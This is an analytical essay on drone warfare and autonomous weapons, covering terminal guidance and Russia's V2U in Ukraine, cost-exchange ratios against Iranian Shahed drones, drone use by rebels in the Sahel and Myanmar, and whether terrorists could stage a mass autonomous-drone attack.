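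The price of guidance matters just as much, and Kirichenko quotes the head of a Ukrainian non-profit who said it can be as low as $25. A $525 drone with an 80% success rate would cost about $656 per hit, a clear saving on either estimate. But he also quotes a manufacturer who said that poorly trained build-your-own kits flooded the front in 2024 and quickly failed.

Even when guidance saves no money, a drone that can finish its attack alone is less vulnerable to jamming, and an army needs fewer flights. To get 100 hits, pilots would have to fly 500 drones at a 20% success rate but only 125 at 80%. CSIS adds that soldiers can learn to operate the new systems in 30 minutes to a day, whereas learning to pilot by hand took extensive flying time. That weakens Calcara's argument that drones need highly trained people, at least for the smallest drones.

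A fourfold saving in pilots matters a lot to Ukraine, which is short of soldiers, because it lets 10,000 pilots do the work of 40,000. It isn't scalability in Russell's sense, though, because someone still has to fly each drone most of the way, so three people couldn't do the same work.

### How far autonomy has come

Claims about autonomy in this war can become outdated within months, so they need dates. In early 2025 CSIS wrote that true autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the number it built that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that neither side had used AI drones at scale, and quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer who called the technology "raw".

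Terminal guidance has since become common. Every mass-produced version of the Molniya now has a basic form of it, according to CSIS's work on Russia, though the software can't distinguish a tank from a tractor.

Russia's V2U goes further, and CSIS thinks it is likely to be a fully autonomous drone. The best evidence is that the V2Us Ukrainian specialists examined from October and November 2025 had no means of communicating with an operator, though the ones they examined that June and July did. Nobody could have picked a target for the later drones during the flight, and their software could apparently find one.

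CSIS also describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. This would make them a drone swarm as well as autonomous weapons. But the attack happened before the communication equipment disappeared, so a person may have been involved, and CSIS acknowledges that it inferred how the drones coordinate. The Institute for the Study of War also reported only 30 to 50 launches a day of what was probably the same drone, in groups of two to six.

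Other people who work on these systems doubt that autonomous weapons have arrived. A Euromaidan Press reporter interviewed more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts for *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (spring 2026) and concluded that no drone yet did everything from navigation to choosing a target without a pilot. One Ukrainian developer disagreed, saying both sides had the capability but weren't using it widely. A Ukrainian officer complained that the AI still missed tanks that people could see.

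Reliability may explain much of this disagreement. Ukraine wants a weapon that finds Russian tanks without hitting its own troops or civilians, and that is difficult to build. A weapon is much easier to build if its owner will tolerate mistakes, and Russia has kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties.

Ukraine has moved in the same direction anyway. In June 2026 its defence ministry said that people fly its medium-range drones to a chosen area, where software takes over, recognises military equipment and guides the drone into it (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*). The ministry didn't make clear whether anyone confirms the target, so, as with the Zaporizhzhia strike, these may or may not be autonomous weapons.

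On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but she does not say that the drones used that day did so. She also cites Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst who thinks Russia is using Ukrainian cities as a testing ground. He counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones over Kyiv within 48 hours, in daylight, when they are easier to shoot down but their cameras can see more. On his account, Russia was calibrating terminal guidance, so the attack may be weak evidence on whether machines are choosing targets.

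Autonomous weapons have therefore probably been in use since 2025, but only in the hundreds or perhaps thousands, while armies use millions of piloted drones. Neither side has tested Russell's prediction that a few people could launch a vast number at once. So far, the stronger state is also the one that most plausibly has an autonomous swarm.

### Iran and the cost of defence

Iran's case depends less on autonomy than on price. Iran pioneered the Shahed drone, which threatens wealthy enemies mainly because they spend so much on stopping it. The usual measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which is what a defender spends to stop one attacking weapon divided by what that weapon cost the attacker. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *David vs. Goliath* puts a Shahed-136 at $20,000–50,000 and an American Patriot interceptor at $4 million. A defender who fires one interceptor at each drone therefore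 has a ratio between 80 and 200.

US and Gulf forces faced this problem in 2026, when they had difficulty with Iran's drones. Zagorodnyuk regards this as evidence that Ukraine's lessons apply to advanced militaries. Those forces don't use a Patriot for every drone, so their actual cost ratio was presumably lower. In April 2024, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and Israel and its allies stopped nearly all of them. One estimate put the cost of the attack at $80 million and the defence at $1 billion, 12.5 times as much.

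A defender can have a bad cost ratio without losing, because the ratio leaves out the value of whatever the drone would have hit. A $4 million interceptor is a bargain if it saves a $100 million radar or a block of flats. The defender may also be much richer. If it has 100 times the attacker's budget, it can spend 50 times as much as the attacker and still run out of money later.

A rich defender may run out of interceptors much sooner than it runs out of money. Suppose Iran launches 1,000 drones costing $35,000 each, or $35 million in total. Stopping them all with Patriots would cost $4 billion. The United States could find $4 billion, but it couldn't get 1,000 new interceptors by the following week. Every interceptor it fires at a drone also leaves one fewer for ballistic missiles, which are harder to stop by other means. A rich defender can therefore outspend its attacker this heavily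 for a few weeks or months, depending on its stocks, and has to find a cheaper way to stop drones in the meantime.

Biddle agrees that expensive long-range defences can't achieve a favourable cost ratio against such cheap drones. He told Saada, Thotli and colleagues (2025), in *Office Hours @ TMP*, that defenders need cheap weapons, and that because these will have a short range, covering a long border will take many of them. He expects defenders to intercept more drones, but not all of them. If a $5,000 interceptor drone could reliably stop a $35,000 Shahed, the defender would spend one seventh as much as the attacker. Both Russia and Ukraine already use interceptor drones that can lock on to a target, though a defender still needs enough of them in the right place.

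Drones cost less than the interceptors used against them, which favours attackers, but the attacker isn't always the weaker side. Russia is much richer than Ukraine and launches hundreds of Shahed-type drones at it in a night. Even Poland and its NATO allies spent far more on intercepting 19 Russian drones in September 2025 than the drones had cost. Iran can use these drones to deplete American stocks of interceptors, but Russia can also use them to deplete the stocks of Ukraine, which is less able to bear the loss.

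The columnist Kinzer argues in *Drones are blowing up old assumptions about US foreign policy* that America's failure to crush Iran and Russia's failure to impose its will on Ukraine show that weaker powers can now resist stronger ones in new ways. He may be right, but as he points out, weaker powers also resisted stronger ones in Algeria and Vietnam, without cheap drones. Iran has ballistic missiles, a large population and extensive mountains, so it would have been hard to crush even without drones.

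Drones have probably helped Iran mainly by making it riskier to attack. They let it threaten bases and cities in countries that could once have expected to be out of range of a poorer neighbour's air force. But a Shahed can't shoot down a bomber, so Iran can retaliate for an air attack without being able to stop it. Ukraine's FPV drones can stop Russian soldiers from reaching the next village, which is more useful to a state trying to keep its territory.

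## What armed groups and terrorists have done with drones

Islamic State was using attack drones before *Slaughterbots* came out. In 2016 one of its drones killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and the next year it announced a dedicated drone unit, as Jacob Ware recounts in *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* (War on the Rocks, 2019). During 2017 the group carried out 60 to 100 drone attacks a month in Iraq and Syria, according to London Politica's *Drones and the Future of African Warfare*. Iraqi forces still retook Mosul from the group that July.

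In January 2018 an unidentified rebel group in Syria sent 13 home-made drones against Russian forces. Scharre describes an attack on one air base, while Ware lists two targets, the bases at Khmeimim and Tartus. Russia said it had stopped all 13 without damage, but admitting otherwise would have been embarrassing. Ware calls the drones a swarm but gives no evidence that they coordinated. They flew to targets programmed in advance, so they weren't autonomous weapons.

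Groups with Iranian support have done much more. The Houthis, who control Yemen's capital, have launched long-range attack drones at Saudi Arabia, Israel and ships in the Red Sea. Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, has surprised Israel's army with cheap attack drones, according to the American magazine Reason. But militias on both sides of Yemen's civil war now use cheap attack drones, so the Houthis' local enemies are copying them, much as Russia copied Ukraine.

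### The Sahel

In September 2023 JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel (the dry belt south of the Sahara), dropped two bombs from a drone on a rival militia in Mali. Neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks, according to *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), which uses figures from ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide. Adding attacks by JNIM's ally, the separatist Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), and the FLA's predecessors brings the total to 235 across four countries.

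Most of these attacks are probably recent. ADF's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026) cites a separate count of just over 30 drone attacks in the Sahel up to June 2025, 82% of them in the last four months of that period. One, on a Malian army base at Boulikessi, killed more than 100 soldiers, though the drones may not have killed most of them. In April 2026 JNIM and the FLA launched simultaneous attacks across Mali, seized several towns and killed the defence minister.

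*Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026), from the US Defense Department's Africa Center for Strategic Studies, concludes that easier access to drones has given non-state groups an advantage and that African governments will need layered defences. The main reason is that these governments used to be the only side with air power. Niccola Milnes, a counterterrorism adviser quoted in Le Point's *Conflits au Sahel* (2026), says Mali had to spend $3–5 million to get one combat unit to the capital, while its enemies could mobilise a few drones and several dozen fighters for a fraction of that.

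Governments can also buy drones, and Mali's Russian allies have done so. Lewis (2026) reports in *Russia’s Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase* that air and drone strikes in Mali rose from just under seven a week to nearly 16 after the April offensive. That comes to about 450 strikes in seven months, roughly twice the number of drone attacks by the rebels in more than three years. The Russian and Malian forces have retaken some of the territory they lost. But deaths from the strikes rose from just under 25 a week to more than 60, and the researchers who compiled the figures expect the civilian deaths to help the rebels recruit.

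Drones now let the rebels threaten aircraft, fuel depots and bases that they could hardly have reached before, but the government side still carries out far more attacks from the air. Drones don't explain the wider insurgency. Deaths linked to militant Islamist groups in Africa have exceeded 20,000 for four years running, according to allAfrica's *Mounting Fatalities Linked to Militant Islamist Violence in Africa Amid Shifting Tactics* (2026), and the first of those years was almost over before JNIM used the two bombs that failed to explode.

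### Groups with and without a state behind them

Foreign governments or their citizens have helped some armed groups use drones. The FLA told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians had trained it for 30 days in 2023, and its drone unit first attacked Russian and Malian troops about ten months later. allAfrica's *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (2026) cites a CNN report that around fifteen Ukrainian specialists are working with the group, one of whom coordinates its operations remotely. The FLA denies that Ukrainians have taken part directly, and Ukraine's government denies supporting illegal armed groups.

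JNIM, however, carried out about 80% of the recorded attacks, and it began using attack drones before the FLA did. Reuters could not establish whether JNIM had benefited from the FLA's training. Experts think both groups bought commercial drones, which smugglers brought in. An armed group can apparently build a serious force of small drones without a state to supply it.

Long-range attack drones are harder to get. The Houthis acquired theirs with Iran's help, and groups without a sponsor don't seem to have used them on nearly the same scale. *Drones as weapons*, from the South African research institute ISS, finds that the type of drone a group gets appears to depend on its outside support, the territory it holds and what its members know.

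An armed group without a state sponsor can get some of the same help from other armed groups. UN experts reported that Islamic State had sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach its African affiliates. Kerry Chávez, a political scientist who studies why groups take up drones, told ISS Today that network affiliations were the strongest predictors of whether a group adopted a drone programme. This is a problem for governments that hope to control drones through export rules, because groups can pass on skills without shipping anything.

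### Myanmar

Myanmar is a better test than Mali of whether drones change the balance between rebels and governments, because the rebels used drones for several years before the army bought them in bulk. Small-scale drone strikes began in December 2021, ten months after the army seized power, according to Narang (2025). Su Mon Thant (2026), in *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific*, counts more than 4,700 drone strikes since the coup, and only the war in Ukraine has had more.

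The rebels had their greatest successes during their early lead. In Operation 1027, an offensive that began in October 2023, they captured 28 towns in the north. By late 2024 the army fully controlled only 21% of the country, according to a BBC study cited by RSIS, a Singaporean institute.

The army responded by buying thousands of drones, as described in the BBC's *Myanmar's army is taking back territory with relentless air strikes*. In July 2025, DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* quoted ACLED's judgement that the military "may gain a clear advantage" that year. The army retook three towns in 2024, nine in 2025 and five by mid-May 2026, according to Myanmar Peace Monitor's *The Junta’s Campaign to Recapture Resistance-Controlled Towns*. The resistance still held up to 87, so the army had recovered only about one in six of the towns it had lost.

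The timing suggests that the army's drones helped, but other things changed at about the same time. The BBC attributes the fall of the towns mainly to China's decision to back the army, and RSIS partly credits conscription. Conventional air strikes also mattered. They were still the army's most common tactic in 2025, according to The Star's *Junta regains ground with drones, ‘human waves’* (2025), though reconnaissance drones increasingly guided them.

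Sterman (2026), in *Under the New Logic of Drone Warfare*, gives the rebel government's count of the army's attacks since 2025:

| Type of attack | Number |
|---|---|
| Air strikes | more than 7,500 |
| Strikes from light manned aircraft | more than 1,600 |
| Drone strikes | 1,459 |

If these categories don't overlap, about one in seven attacks was made with drones. The light aircraft are crewed recreational machines, some of them powered paragliders. Their use counts against the idea that everyone wants to use fewer people. Russell's scalability matters to someone who is short of willing helpers, but an army that conscripts its soldiers can apparently find enough people to crew paragliders.

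ACLED counts several drone strikes on the same place on the same day as one event, and a strike during a battle as part of the battle, according to *The war from the sky* (2025). An army that bombs villages from a distance will therefore appear to use drones more than rebels who use them mainly while fighting. Even so, Myanmar's army does seem to use drones more than the resistance. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* recorded 40 drone strikes by the army and 12 by resistance forces in the first eight weeks of 2026.

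The rebels have struggled to catch up again. They lack jamming equipment and air defences, while the army can buy from China and Russia. Centre on Armed Groups' *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar* adds that the rebels' drone units are fragmented, which makes large coordinated operations difficult. But drones still let the rebels do things they couldn't do in 2021. In May 2025 one group used a drone to bring down a military helicopter, according to Stratsea's *Myanmar’s Drone War*.

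Drones probably helped Myanmar's rebels take towns, then helped the army take a few of them back. LSE's *How Myanmar’s War Became the World’s Second Biggest Drone Fight* concludes that drones played a significant part in shaping the war but did not decide it by themselves. The rebels' lead in drones lasted about three years, long enough for them to capture a lot of territory, and the army has so far recovered only a small part of it.

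### What comparisons across wars can show

Chávez's finding concerns who adopts drones, so it doesn't show whether rebels with drones win more often than rebels without them. If well-connected groups are more likely to get drones, they are probably also more likely to have money, recruits and experienced commanders. Anyone who simply compared win rates would then attribute to drones victories that these groups might have won anyway.

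Two articles on Africa have a similar limitation because they are mainly about drones that governments buy. allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* argues that drones rarely deliver victory, and Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren't the Solution to Africa's Security Crises* finds that they haven't dramatically shifted the balance for the continent's militaries. Both are consistent with Allen's finding about armed groups, since a weapon can fail to defeat an insurgency and still be very useful to the insurgents, who only have to survive.

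The war in Sudan shows why the effects of drones should not be judged only by whether they bring victory. Both main parties have used drones to gain ground and neither has won, but Schlindwein (2026), in *Drohnen in Afrikas Kriegen*, reports that combat drones have killed thousands of civilians in that war. On 22 November 2026, drones struck Khartoum, the government-held capital, for more than two hours.

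### Terrorist cells and individuals

No publicly known attack by a terrorist cell or an individual has come close to the film's scenario, and none is known to have used drones that chose their own victims. One of the best-known small plots, the attempt to kill Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro with exploding drones in August 2018, failed.

Ware argued in 2019 that terrorists would want autonomous weapons because they would be cheap, hard to trace and safe for the attacker. Someone unwilling to die could carry out an attack that used to require a suicide bomber. He expected terrorists to develop the weapons, buy them or obtain them through leaks.

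Ware's argument about safety is better than his argument about traceability. Many terrorist groups want people to know which attacks are theirs. Islamic State's newsletter celebrated one of its drone attacks in 2017 as "a new source of horror". An untraceable weapon is more attractive to a government that wants to murder an exile, or to an individual who hopes to strike twice. Ware is also unclear about urgency, because in his conclusion he calls the likelihood of a killer-robot attack low, then calls the threat imminent.

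In *Power to the People* (2019), the terrorism historian Audrey Kurth Cronin traces how dynamite and the Kalashnikov spread from their original users to terrorists and insurgents. She argues that violent groups seldom adopt the most advanced technology. They prefer things that are cheap, simple, easy to carry and widely available, and they often use them in ways the inventors never expected.

Piloted commercial drones fit this pattern well, and armed groups took them up quickly. Large numbers of autonomous weapons don't fit it yet, because nobody can buy them in a shop. Cronin's history therefore supports Scharre about the present and Russell about the longer term. Dynamite and Kalashnikovs spread because factories made them in huge quantities for other customers, and Russell fears the same will happen with drones. But dynamite mostly led to more terrorist bombs, not to massacres on the scale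 of a war, so we can't predict from widespread access alone how many people terrorists will kill with a weapon.

### Would attacking civilians be easier?

Choussat, who works at the Center for AI Safety, argues that people who judge this threat by how autonomous weapons perform in battle will underestimate it. An autonomous weapon in Ukraine has to tell friendly troops from enemy ones, see through camouflage and decoys, and damage armoured vehicles, but someone who wants to kill civilians indiscriminately doesn't need a weapon that can do any of this. Choussat concludes that autonomous weapons will be capable of a massacre before they are good enough for an army, and that the technology is ready or very nearly so.

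He is probably right about the order, and Russia's tolerance of the V2U's mistakes is consistent with that. His argument also means that slow progress towards reliable military autonomy isn't very reassuring. But the argument applies only to indiscriminate killing, not to the film's attacks on chosen victims.

Choussat's other main argument is that cities are hard to defend. A government can protect a military base or a parliament, but not every place where people gather. Buildings block the defenders' view, and shooting at drones above a crowd may hurt the people below. Most defences also have to be in place before the attack.

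Armies in Ukraine have covered long stretches of road with nets, but countries at peace are unlikely to do the same in their cities. Ware quotes an estimate that protecting Western cities would cost billions of dollars, and it would take years. Even then, an attacker may respond to defences in one place by choosing another. Police can reasonably hope to protect a stadium for an afternoon or an airport all year round, but most people on most days depend mainly on somebody discovering a drone plot before the attack.

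Easier software removes only one of the obstacles, which strengthens that defence. JNIM has territory, money, smugglers and many fighters, yet it has averaged only about five drone attacks a month. Milnes says that armed groups in the Sahel struggle to replace the drones they lose in training or combat, partly because of the heat and sand. She thinks that one of JNIM's attacks in April 2026 needed at least a year of preparation. A cell that wanted thousands of drones would have to acquire far more than JNIM has ever used, with far fewer people.

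Autonomy would ease some of this, because groups lose drones while training pilots, and a drone that flies itself requires less training. But the group would still have to produce, store and test the drones, and somebody could notice at each step. If every purchase or helper independently had a 1% chance of alerting the police, a plot with 50 of them would have about a 40% chance of discovery, and a plot with 500 would have a chance of more than 99%. Real risks aren't independent, and some police forces miss obvious warnings, but large plots are generally much harder to hide than small ones.

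A state sponsor could solve the production problem and much of the secrecy problem. Choussat suggests that governments might give indiscriminate drones to terrorist proxies, which seems more plausible than a cell building thousands by itself. But the sponsor would risk the victim's government identifying it and retaliating. Iran has armed the Houthis and Hezbollah for years and taken that risk with ordinary drones, but a massacre in a foreign capital would be far more dangerous for the sponsor. Choussat expects such weapons to be most useful to rogue states that want a deterrent, which gives those states a reason to keep them under control.

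Terrorists also have to want this kind of attack. Myanmar's rebels have the skills to attack civilians with drones but have generally not done so, according to Stratsea, presumably because they hope to govern them. Groups that do want massacres already have simpler methods, including guns and vehicles. Ware points out that terrorists rarely use chemical weapons, cluster munitions and several other weapons they could get, and thinks stigma is part of the reason. That gives campaigners an argument for a treaty even if terrorists would never sign it, though stigma is unlikely to restrain a group that welcomes being hated.

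### What the absence of an attack proves

In September 2017 the director of the FBI told the US Senate that drones were an imminent terrorist threat to American cities. Nine years later, no attack like the film's massacre has happened anywhere. This is evidence against predictions that one was about to happen, but only weak evidence that the risk is small. Even if the chance of such an attack had been 10% every year, the chance of nine years without one would have been about 39%.

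The absence is even weaker evidence about Russell's own prediction. He expected terrorists to get these weapons after major powers had mass-produced them. No government is known to have mass-produced small anti-personnel autonomous weapons, so for most of the past nine years terrorists had no such weapons to buy.

Terrorists could have bought a few dozen piloted drones at any time since 2017. Armed groups have used them in hundreds of attacks, but terrorist cells outside war zones have rarely used them. Either the cells find other weapons easier, or the police catch them, or few are interested in using drones. Cheaper autonomous weapons would weaken the first explanation more than the other two.
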